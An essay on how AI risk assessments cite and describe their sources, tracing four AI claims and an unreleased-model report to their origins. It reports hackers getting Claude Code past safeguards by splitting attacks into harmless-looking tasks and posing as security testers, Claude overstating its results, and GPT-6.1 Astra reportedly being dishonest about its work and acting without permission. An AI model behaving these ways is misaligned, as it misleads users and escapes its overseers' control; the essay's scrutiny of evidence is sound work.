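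One argument for the old rule was that reviewers have at least looked at a conference paper, so readers may need less of a warning. But peer review does not remove a financial interest, which is why medical journals ask authors to declare theirs even when reviewers have approved the article. Readers who rely on the definition printed in 2026 will also conclude that the AlphaFold 3 article did not come from industry.

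OpenScholar and Octo are wrongly marked, since most of their authors worked for universities or a nonprofit. The Allen Institute's own language model, OLMo 2, correctly has no mark. The first edition's writers made similar mistakes. They marked a document from the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, and a paper by five researchers then at Princeton University, though they had left another paper by the same five people unmarked two entries earlier.

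The October update omitted the asterisk from an Anthropic post about its security testing, a Google blog post about using AI to defend against hackers, and Google DeepMind's announcement of Genie 3, a model that generates virtual worlds. The 2026 report added the asterisk to the Genie 3 announcement.

These errors change the overall picture only a little: adding the nine missing asterisks would raise the count from 57 to 66 of the first 150 references. They matter more to a reader checking a single claim, whose source may be one of those missing a mark. The errors also suggest that a more detailed scheme would be harder to apply accurately, since this label depends on one fact, usually printed on the source's first page, and a team with help checking citations still made these mistakes.

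### Attribution in the prose

The International AI Safety Report often states in the sentence itself where a claim comes from, which is the preferred practice under ICD 206. For example, one sentence in its list of key developments since 2025 begins "Security analyses by AI companies indicate". This has much the same effect as an asterisk, but readers can understand it without knowing what the asterisk means.

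Describing a source in words also works where there are no asterisks. The list of key developments has no reference numbers, and neither do the boxes of "key information" that open each section. Busy officials are likely to read these parts first, and may read nothing else. They can learn about a source there only if the writers describe it. In the box on biological risks, for example, they learn that "one study" found a recent model better than 94 percent of experts at solving problems with virology experiments, but they don't learn who carried out the study.

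Some of the attributions tell readers more than the asterisk could. The International AI Safety Report notes that the Frontier Model Forum, "an AI industry consortium", helped fund a study of how much AI helps novices with biology. The reference has no asterisk, so without those words readers would not know that companies had helped fund it. The report also gives a useful source descriptor, though not under that name, for its figure of about $10,000 for refining a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It says "reportedly" and adds that DeepSeek had not reported the much larger cost of the initial training.

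Other descriptors are only partly informative. According to the report, "one AI developer" found in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work of breaking into computer systems. Readers can tell that the developer was describing the misuse of its own product, but not which developer it was, how it arrived at the percentage or whether anyone else had seen the records.

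The attribution fails in one of the most important passages on biological risk. The International AI Safety Report cites "a recently published real-world uplift study" as showing that AI systems without the relevant safeguards gave people substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. An uplift study compares people who have an AI model with people who have, for instance, only the internet. The source, reference 33*, is Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in which the company describes a test of its own models, but the report's wording suggests a research paper.

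The International AI Safety Report cites two earlier uplift studies that found little or no effect. It warns that these studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants and had become outdated as models improved. It gives no such details for Anthropic's study, although that is the only one of the three for which it reports a substantial effect.

Anthropic's involvement does not make the result wrong. A company that sells a model has an obvious reason not to announce that the model could help someone acquire a biological weapon, which makes the finding more believable. But Anthropic may also benefit from the finding, because it presents itself as unusually careful about safety and the result shows that its models are capable. Readers could weigh these motives if the sentence began "In a test of its own models, Anthropic found". The asterisk alerts them to Anthropic's involvement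 only if they know what it means and look up number 33.

Quotations can preserve a source's caution, and the International AI Safety Report uses many in a table on trends in cyberattacks. The table draws on 14 sources, 11 of which have asterisks. Under the words "Confirmed use of AI systems in real operations", the report quotes an industry source as saying that a rise in attacks "may reflect adversaries' increasing use of AI". The source was speculating about the cause of the rise, so the quotation does not confirm that AI was used. Because the report quotes the source instead of paraphrasing it, a careful reader can notice the mismatch without opening the source.

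The International AI Safety Report also describes the evidence as a whole. Under "Evidence gaps" in the cyberattack section, it explains that evidence of attackers' use of AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, the information that companies and governments gather about hackers. It adds that these sources "rarely allow for confident attribution", since attacks may have increased for other reasons. In the biology section, it warns that testers report their results in varying detail and sometimes withhold sensitive results entirely.

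These passages serve part of the purpose of ICD 206's source summary statement, but they don't identify the sources that matter most to the main judgements. Identifying them in the biology section would have meant explaining how much the case that AI substantially helps novices depended on a single company's test.

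## The UN panel's preliminary report of 2026

Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report has no marks on its references. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, and more than 2,600 people applied to join, according to its *FAQ*. Like the IPCC, it assesses existing research and doesn't prescribe policy.

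The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. The members had only about three months to write it and left wider consultation with outside experts for later. The report covers health, schools, jobs, elections and languages as well as safety, so its sources are even more varied than those of the International AI Safety Report.

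### A list with no key

The Panel lists 386 numbered references, with no key and no marks for industry authorship, peer review or reliability. Readers who know the preprint servers can recognise many preprints by the server's name or web address in the entry. Some entries have only a document code that a layperson would not recognise.

Industry authorship is easy to see when a company is the named publisher, as with OpenAI's "Preparedness framework" (reference 13), but not when a company's staff publish under their own names. For example, the Panel cites a conference paper on a test called MLE-Bench (108) for AI's progress at machine-learning engineering. OpenAI staff wrote it, but the entry gives only their names and the conference.

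A few entries include written notes. The most useful is in reference 173, a forecast of AI's next ten years. It explains that the forecast is based on 21 group sessions and 32 interviews, with over 270 researchers from 36 countries. This is close to a source descriptor, because it shows that the forecast depends on expert opinion and how broad the consultation was. But the same forecast also appears as reference 4, without the note.

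The Panel describes some weaknesses of the evidence as a whole. It warns that studies of AI's economic effects mostly cover advanced economies, large firms and formal work, and may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. This frank account of what the sources leave out would suit a source summary statement, but the Panel gives no similar account of how reliable the sources are.

### What ICD 206 would have required

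The table compares some of the entries with the requirements of ICD 206.

| Reference | What the entry contains | What ICD 206 would require |
|---|---|---|
| 214: OpenAI, on the number of ChatGPT users | Company, date and the words "Company communication", but no title or address | A title, an identifier, a saved copy if the document might change or was not stored, and a descriptor of OpenAI's interest |
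| 158: University of Cambridge report on AI toys | "Unpublished report, available via Apollo repository" | The repository's identifier, and a descriptor if the study's size or method affects a judgement |
| 169: Web page by the evaluator METR on how long a task AI can complete | Date (8 May 2026) and address | The same details, and a copy kept for at least a year because the page changes |
| 189: Review of AI tutoring in schools, cited for the share of people who are offline | Full publication details | The original source of the figure, or an explanation of how the review supports it |
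| 345 and 346: Two papers on African languages in healthcare | Different authors and titles, but the same web address | An identifier for each paper that leads to that paper and no other |

The panel's report cites reference 214, an OpenAI communication, to support the claim that AI use has grown rapidly worldwide. OpenAI issued it while announcing a $110 billion private funding round, when the company had an obvious reason to emphasize its popularity. The entry doesn't show whether the communication itself was private, and a reader has no document to look up.

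In its executive summary, the Panel states that "over a billion people now use conversational AI weekly". The summary has no reference numbers, but the Panel describes the evidence well in a footnote on page 33. It explains there that OpenAI reports nearly a billion weekly ChatGPT users, that other companies report hundreds of millions, and that no provider publishes a comparable total across platforms. The claim is plausible, but people who read only the summary won't learn that it depends on companies counting their own users, or that one person may use several chatbots.

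Reference 158 misleadingly calls the Cambridge report "unpublished". Anyone can download the report, and the Panel gives its permanent identifier in reference 311. The Panel probably meant that no journal had published the report, but a reader could easily mistake it for an unpublished evaluation. "University report, not in a journal" would have been clearer.

The entry for METR's page is complete, but METR updates the page as it tests new models, so a reader who opens it a year later may find different numbers. The same applies to reference 19, a leaderboard run by the company Scale AI. The Panel cites it for a rise in the top score on a hard exam from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. The entry is dated 2025, but the Panel's chart of these scores runs into 2026, so readers can't tell when the figure was taken from the page.

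### One source under several numbers

About 40 works appear in the list more than once, so the 386 entries cover about 340 different works. The review of AI tutoring appears as entries 177 and 189, the Cambridge toy report appears as entries 158, 309 and 311, and a guidance note from the Council of Europe appears four times.

The Panel states many findings twice, first in a general chapter and later in a chapter arranged by subject, with a different reference number each time. For example, it reports in both chapters that attackers tricked AI coding tools in up to 84 percent of attempts, citing reference 111 in the first and 223 in the second. Both numbers refer to the same preprint, but a reader who saw them would reasonably think that two studies had found the figure. The members probably drafted the chapters separately and then combined their reference lists.

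ICD 206 doesn't forbid repeated endnotes, and readers of reports written under it expect a source to appear more than once. But in a scientific reference list, readers usually assume a new number means a new source. A source summary statement would also have helped, because the writers would have had to check which sources corroborated one another.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is also in the list twice, as 10 and 21. The Panel cites it for claims ranging from AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad to the weakness of safety testing. Under ICD 206, the Panel would preferably cite the original source for each claim. Citing an assessment instead of its sources hides what type of sources they are, including any asterisk that marked them as coming from industry. It can also make the two assessments, both led by Bengio, seem to confirm each other when one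 is repeating the other.

Some of the numbered citations lead to sources that don't seem to support the claim. The Panel cites the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 (291) for a statement about what countries need in order to govern AI, which must be a numbering error. It cites a 2017 study of the One Laptop per Child programme (84) for gains from well-designed AI tools in schools. That study may hold lessons for AI, but it can't be direct evidence about today's tools. Labels for source type wouldn't have prevented either problem, but a writer who had to describe each source beside the claim would probably have noticed both.

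### Evidence from the companies under evaluation

The Panel warns that methods for evaluating AI safety are "designed largely by the companies being evaluated". It adds that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Yet readers often can't tell which of the Panel's own claims come from developers.

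For example, the Panel writes that "AI developers are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code". The source (109) is a post on Google's blog by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about "momentum and innovation at Google scale", so the Panel has apparently applied one company's figure to developers in general. If the Panel had followed ICD 206's preference for describing a source in the text, it would have written "Google's chief executive says" and would have been unlikely to generalize the figure.

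The Panel is also vague about sources in its account of AI's hacking abilities, which features Anthropic's Mythos model. The account lists five findings, including a flaw that went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Only one finding has a reference, to a Mozilla post about flaws that AI helped find in its Firefox browser. Mozilla can count the flaws in its own software, so its figures are better evidence than a developer's praise for its own model. Readers can't judge the sources of the other four findings in this way.

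Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticized the Panel for warning about developers' self-assessment and then relying on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". Their examples were benchmark scores and the estimated growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The criticism is fair for the Google figure but less convincing for the task-length estimate, which comes from METR. METR is a nonprofit that doesn't sell models, though it depends on developers for some of its access to them. "Developer-adjacent" is a vague source type label that blurs this difference.

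The Panel couldn't have avoided developers' evidence altogether. Tucker and colleagues asked for an explanation of how the Panel corrects for such evidence. A descriptor beside each developer source would have been a first step toward that explanation.

The Panel seems to accept the principle for AI systems, since it calls for "transparent data lineage that connects every generated claim back to reliable evidence". Readers of its own report would also benefit from being able to trace each claim to its evidence.

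### The members' interests and the sources' interests

A reader may want to know about the interests of both the people who wrote the assessment and the people who produced its sources. Most of the public argument about the Panel has concerned its members and funders.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* noted in June 2026 that four panel members hold their main jobs at large US technology companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists people at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, and one at the Russian bank Sberbank. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia when the General Assembly appointed the members, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

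The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its findings don't need UN approval. Its members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but the preliminary report contains no declarations of interest. It lists its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence of improper influence. They wanted the Panel to publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts, and they wanted a standing committee to handle conflicts.

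Their own article shows how little space a disclosure needs. One note at the end discloses that Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the Panel, and another that the outlet, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both facts help readers judge the article, though neither refutes it.

The dispute grew in September. On the 21st, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced an advance, unedited brief on a security breach by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Four days later, Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN's acknowledgement of "conflicts" of interest, as reported in the headline, would not show that the ties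 had changed any of the Panel's conclusions.

Source descriptors would not have settled this dispute, because they describe the people behind a source and Ahmed's complaint was about the people assessing it. Declarations of interest and rules on when a member must step aside address that complaint. Descriptors address the problem of turning Google's figure into a claim about the whole industry, which could have happened even if none of the 40 members had outside interests.

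The Panel reports that an AI health assistant in "a national digital health application" was 93 percent accurate at sorting patients, against 85 percent for "a comparable foreign solution". It names neither product nor country. The source (184) is a trade magazine article about an assistant built on GigaChat, an AI model from Sberbank's group. One Panel member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank. Nothing in the report indicates that he had any part in choosing the example, and the result may be sound. But a reader would have to know both his job and the product's name to see the connection, and would still need to find out who ran the test.

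Members also have a stake in their own research, and at least nine of the 40 have work in the reference list. This is normal, because governments want leading researchers on such panels and leading researchers publish a lot. A short note, such as "by a Panel member", would let readers take that stake into account.

### Rules for the 2027 report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has promised a first comprehensive report in 2027. According to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page, its next annual report is due to inform a second meeting of governments, to be held in New York in May 2027. In the preliminary report, the Panel lists its next steps as further briefs, consultation with scientists and attention to what governments say at these meetings. It does not mention rules for choosing or describing sources among these steps.

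The resolution left room for such rules. The Council on Foreign Relations explained that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text that didn't set out how the Panel should decide its working methods. At the IPCC, by contrast, all member governments meet to decide the rules.

Tucker and colleagues thought the Panel could, on its own authority, publish a method for assessing evidence. They also asked it to express how strong the evidence is for each position, but they did not propose labels or descriptors for individual sources. If the Panel chose to write descriptors for the about 340 different works, each of its 40 members would have to describe eight or nine, a modest task for a report of this size.

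## Four AI claims traced to their sources

Source descriptors are worth writing only if they can warn readers about claims that later fail. Four AI claims from 2024 and 2025 make a good test. Two came from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one from Anthropic and one from staff at OpenAI. An analyst could have written a descriptor for each on the day it appeared, using only public information, though readers might not have acted on the warning.

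Anyone who knows how a claim turned out can easily pick out the right clue. To limit this hindsight, the descriptors below all cover the same questions, based on the factors in ICD 206: who made the claim, what they stood to gain, where the data came from, and whether an outsider could check that data.

### AI and scientific discovery

Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, reported that an AI tool helped scientists at a large US company discover 44 percent more new materials. According to the preprint, the company gave the tool to 1,018 scientists in three waves from May 2022 and chose at random which teams got it first. Scientists with the tool also filed 39 percent more patent applications, and product prototypes using the new materials rose by 17 percent. The best scientists benefited most, while 82 percent of the scientists surveyed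 were less satisfied with their work.

Economists had little evidence on whether AI speeds up real research, and a preprint about a randomized study of a thousand scientists seemed to provide some. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered the findings, according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*. The preprint also reached policymakers. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a 27 March 2025 report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, and a 1 April publication by the European Central Bank.

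MIT had begun a confidential review in early February 2025, so the Congressional Research Service and the central bank cited the preprint while the review was under way or just after it. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists whom the author had thanked for their guidance, had reported concerns about the research. An outside computer scientist had also raised concerns, according to Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study*.

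On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn. MIT had already told the author to request this, but the author had not. MIT did not disclose the outcome of its review, citing student privacy laws, so the public still doesn't know exactly what was wrong with the data.

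An analyst could have written this descriptor when the preprint came out:

> This preprint has not been peer-reviewed. Its only author is a graduate student in economics at MIT. The data come from a US company that the author does not name, so we cannot ask the company to confirm them. The author reports that the company assigned the tool at random. We do not know whether anyone else has seen the data.

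This would have made a careful reader hesitate, because one person vouched for everything, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the Congressional Research Service from citing the study. Plenty of honest economics papers have a single author and use data from an unnamed company, since companies often share data only on condition of anonymity. Excluding all such papers from an assessment would mean losing a lot of good research.

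The final sentence of the descriptor is the most useful. The preprint's first page mentions a fellowship from the National Science Foundation, an approval number from MIT's ethics committee, and a seminar at the National Bureau of Economic Research. An analyst could easily have listed these instead, which would have made the preprint look better vetted than it was. None of them shows that anyone had checked the data. The fellowship supported the student, the ethics approval covered only the survey, and people at a seminar normally comment on the results they are shown.

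Readers could see two weaknesses in the preprint, its single author and the unnamed company, but not the fault in the data. Nobody relying on public information could have known about the review between early February and 16 May. After that date, readers of reports that had already cited the preprint needed a correction. In 2005, the WMD Commission proposed a flagging system for such cases.

### AI and ransomware

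Ransomware is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper (preprint) from April 2025, reported that 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83 percent, came from "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Michael Siegel and Sander Zeijlemaker of MIT's Sloan School of Management wrote it with two employees of Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

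The claim became stronger as people repeated it, starting in the paper itself. The executive summary states that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", although a group that uses AI may carry out many attacks without it. MIT Sloan then published an article titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, a copy of a report by The Register. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told security professionals that the figure came from "comprehensive, real-world data". TechRadar inverted the figure in its headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*.

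The paper's own numbers undermine the figure. The authors listed eight ransomware groups that they believed used AI, with the number of attacks by each. These numbers add up to exactly 2,272, so the authors had counted every attack by these groups as an AI attack. They did not show that AI had played a part in any particular one.

The total of 2,811 also seems flawed. It exactly matches the number of 2024 attacks by the ten groups that a later table lists as "AI Associated", so it seems to leave out attacks by the many other groups. If so, the 80.83 percent is the share of the ten groups' attacks that came from eight of them, and the rest came from Play and Medusa, which are also listed as "AI Associated".

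The evidence of AI use was thin for at least one of the eight groups. The source cited for Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, was a web page with thephrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title. This is a prediction about the group's activity in 2025, but the attacks took place in 2024.

Security specialists objected publicly. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that Kevin Beaumont wrote that the paper had described almost every major ransomware group as using AI "without any evidence", and that this was untrue of the many groups he monitored. Beaumont also pointed out that Emotet, one of the paper's examples, had not existed for years. MIT Sloan removed the paper from its website. Siegel replied that a new version was coming and that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and "we should find a way to measure it", although the paper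 had already given a measurement to two decimal places.

MIT Sloan also gave its own article a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Church's article is now titled *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* and has an editor's note about removing references to "a working paper that is being updated following recent reviews". The note doesn't mention the 80 percent figure, so readers who had seen the figure there would not learn from the note that it was in doubt.

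In April 2025, an analyst could have written:

> This working paper is not peer-reviewed. Two of the four authors work for Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products, and a third advises the company. The authors do not name the source of their attack data. They count every attack by a group they believe uses AI, whether or not AI played a part in that attack.

Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* page listed the third author, Siegel, as an adviser before the paper came out. The paper contains no statement about conflicts of interest, so an analyst would have had to search for this connection. There is a clue in the paper's recommendations, which advise companies to use AI to measure cyber risk and cite a Safe Security blog post about how the company is transforming that field.

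This descriptor would have warned almost any reader, because its last sentence alone shows that the authors had not measured how many attacks used AI. An analyst could have written it without inside knowledge, since nearly all of the information was in the paper. But an analyst who read only the title page might have written "MIT working paper", and MIT's reputation would have made the claim more believable.

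Safe Security's commercial interest was a reason to check the figure closely, but the figure was wrong because of counting errors. Researchers with no commercial tie could have made the same ones.

### Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. According to the company, hackers working for the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers had broken into a handful of them.

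The hackers built a system that split each break-in into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical work".

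The wording soon became broader. In its shorter web summary of 13 November, Anthropic wrote that the hackers had used AI for 80 to 90 percent "of the campaign", which could include choosing the targets. In *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, the law firm Paul, Weiss told clients that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 percent "of the operation independently". Underhill (2025) wrote of "up to 90%" of the intrusion activity in *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign*. The International AI Safety Report later repeated the percentage without naming Anthropic.

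Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's report. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces of the attack, such as internet addresses the hackers had used, that other security teams could have looked for in their own records. It expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state had sponsored the group but did not give its reasons.

Anthropic did not explain how it calculated the percentage either, saying only that it had analysed the pace, number and pattern of requests. In its first worked example, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the second, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shorter times in each example go together, and the longer times do too, people account for about 3 to 5 percent of the working time. Anthropic's estimate for people is 10 to 20 percent, so it must have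 counted something other than time or included work that the examples leave out.

Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only what the hackers did with Claude. Any work they did by hand or with another company's model would not appear in Anthropic's records, so the true share of human work could be higher than the estimate.

Claude's reports of its own actions were also unreliable. Anthropic found that it "frequently overstated findings" to the hackers and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Anyone who reconstructs the campaign from Claude's records has to separate its real successes from invented ones. Anthropic said it had validated the successful break-ins but did not say how. Its investigators also used Claude "extensively" to analyse the data. An intelligence analyst who used an AI tool this way would have to describe it under the 2024 standard for open sources.

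Anthropic has a partial answer to these criticisms. It notified the authorities and shared information with affected organizations where appropriate, so some people outside the company could contradict it if it were wrong. Naming the victims might have harmed them. The hackers relied mostly on common open-source tools, which leave fewer distinctive traces than specially written software. None of this helps a reader who has only the public report. Readers face much the same problem with tests that the public knows only from summaries.

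An analyst could have written this on 13 November:

> This is a company report on the misuse of Anthropic's own AI model. Anthropic could see only what the hackers did with Claude, and it used Claude to help analyse the evidence. The report does not name the victims, include technical traces of the attack or explain how Anthropic arrived at 80 to 90 percent. We have found no independent account.

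After reading this, a sensible reader would probably still believe that the attack happened, because a company has little reason to invent a story in which spies misuse its product, but would be much less sure of the percentage. A fair summary of the evidence is "A company reports that hackers used its AI model for most of the technical work."

Anthropic also had something to gain. In the same report, it argued that Claude's hacking abilities make it crucial for defence, and it encouraged security teams to use AI. A source type label such as "company publication" would have alerted readers to a possible bias but not to the limits on what the company could see.

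Anthropic has corrected one detail in its web summary, which originally said that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day it changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The full report already had the more modest version, so a reader who compared the two documents could have noticed the error. No label could show whether the 80 to 90 percent figure is right, because only Anthropic holds the records that contain the evidence. Unlike the other three claims, this one has been neither withdrawn nor confirmed.

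### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unanswered questions, which fellow mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted on social media that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

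Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of such a paper. Demis Hassabis, the head of rival Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologized.

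The mistake came from two ambiguous expressions, "found solutions" and "open". The Decoder criticized the first because a person can find a solution either by working it out or by looking it up. "Open" described what one website's owner knew, but Weil used it to describe what mathematicians had achieved. The word "credible" had caused a similar misunderstanding in the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney gave a fuller account the next month in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of reports by researchers who had used the model. GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten others. The website listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of October. Sellke and Sawhney explained that "open" roughly meant that at least one professional had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find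 it.

Their examples show how easily mathematicians can overlook a solution. The answer to problem 1043 was in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the proof was in an earlier paper in German. The solution to problem 515 was in a paper that mentioned neither the problem nor Erdős. Finding these papers was useful, and Bloom praised GPT-5's ability to search the literature. GPT-5 also contributed one new idea, which Sawhney and Sellke used, along with suggestions from commenters on the website, to settle problem 848.

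On the day of Weil's post, an analyst could have written:

> The source is a social media post by an OpenAI vice-president about OpenAI's own model. We have found no confirmation from outside the company. A mathematician who worked on the search wrote only that the problems were "listed as open" on a website run by Thomas Bloom. We have not asked Bloom what "open" means there.

This descriptor would have worked well. It shows that the person with the most to gain from the claim also stated it most strongly, and its last sentence would probably have prompted the analyst to email Bloom. The post's visible weaknesses were its author's stake in the claim and the lack of outside confirmation. No descriptor could have shown that the solutions were already in print, but the analyst could have learned this by asking Bloom.

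Another section of the same collection describes a harder fault to catch. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several false starts, it produced a correct proof of half the answer, and they worked out the rest themselves. They then found that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the full answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5 had given the same proof as Alon without crediting him. If they had published at once, even a full description of the AI tool would not have revealed where the proof came from.

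The weakness in Weil's claim was in its source, and a descriptor should not have suggested anything about what AI could or couldn't do. The claim's failure did not show that AI can't do original mathematics. GPT-5 had already contributed a new idea to problem 848, and AI has since proved major open problems.

### How simpler labels would have done

The IPCC and the International AI Safety Report use quicker methods than writing source descriptors. The table applies their rules to all four claims to show whether those methods would have caught them too.

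| Claim | Under the IPCC's rule on sources | Asterisk under the 2026 definition | Weakness visible on the day | What no label could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helped scientists discover 44 percent more materials | Allowed after a check | No | One author and an unnamed company | Whether the data were sound |
| AI-enabled groups carried out 80 percent of ransomware attacks | Allowed after a check | No | Authors from a vendor, an unnamed dataset and a faulty count | Very little, since the main faults were in the paper |
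| AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign | Full report allowed after a check | Yes | A company reporting on its own product, with little for outsiders to check | How much work the hackers did without Claude |
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Excluded as a social media post | Yes | An executive's post about the company's own model | That the solutions were already in print |

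Under the 2026 definition, neither MIT paper would have had an asterisk. The preprint had no industry author, and exactly half of the ransomware paper's authors worked for Safe Security. If Safe Security counts as an AI company, the ransomware paper would have had an asterisk under the 2025 definition. Anthropic's report, which nobody has withdrawn, would have had one.

The IPCC's rule would have excluded only Weil's post, which did the least lasting damage because Bloom corrected it quickly. Whether the other three sources got through would have depended on how well the authors checked them. A careful check would have stopped the ransomware figure but probably not the study of the unnamed laboratory.

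The label "preprint" would have applied to both MIT papers and to many of the references in the International AI Safety Report 2026. Readers can't distrust all of them equally. To single out the Toner-Rodgers preprint, they would have needed to know that only one person, a student, was known to have seen the data.

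## Evaluations whose full results are not published

No outsider could check the data behind the MIT preprint on new materials or the percentage in Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign. AI risk reports also depend on many unpublished evaluations that outsiders cannot check.

### How much of a test the public can see

In the most open evaluations, researchers publish the questions, the model's answers, the scoring rules and the code, and anyone can download the model, so a sceptical team can rerun the test. A system card usually has only the developer's summary and a score. An outside evaluator may publish a fuller report, but the company may have removed some of the evidence from it. The least open case is a press account, in which a journalist reports what somebody at the company said about an internal test.

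How much a tester saw and how much readers can see are separate matters. An evaluator who spends three months inside a company may have far better evidence than academics who test the public version of its model, but the academics can show readers everything they did.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold material. A list of hard questions about growing a virus could help someone grow one. Once test questions are public, a developer may accidentally train a model on them, which inflates the model's later scores. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

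### GPT-6.1 Astra: from an internal test to a citation

On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff in an interview that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

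The claim had already lost much of its detail by this point. OpenAI's staff presumably have a record of each test task, what the model did, and the rule for deciding what counted as deception. The Journal's readers learned from the article's opening that deception had increased, but not by how much. The words "higher levels of deception" would fit a rise from 1 to 2 percent of tasks or from 10 to 40 percent.

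Reuters relayed the story under the headline "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". Someone who reads only this headline knows that the source was a newspaper, but not whether the newspaper had a leaked document or an executive speaking on the record. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, published on 3 October, used the same headline without "WSJ reports".

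Other outlets made the claim harder to trace or changed it. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) links to a Reddit thread as its source for the cancellation. One News Page's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) credits the Journal, but its summary says the model tried to use outside tools "despite knowing it would be unsafe". Zeff wrote only that using them "might be unsafe". A panel that relied on this summary would report that a model had knowingly taken a risk, a more alarming claim than Zeff's.

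*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI also confirmed it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Both accounts come from OpenAI, so they are not independent sources.

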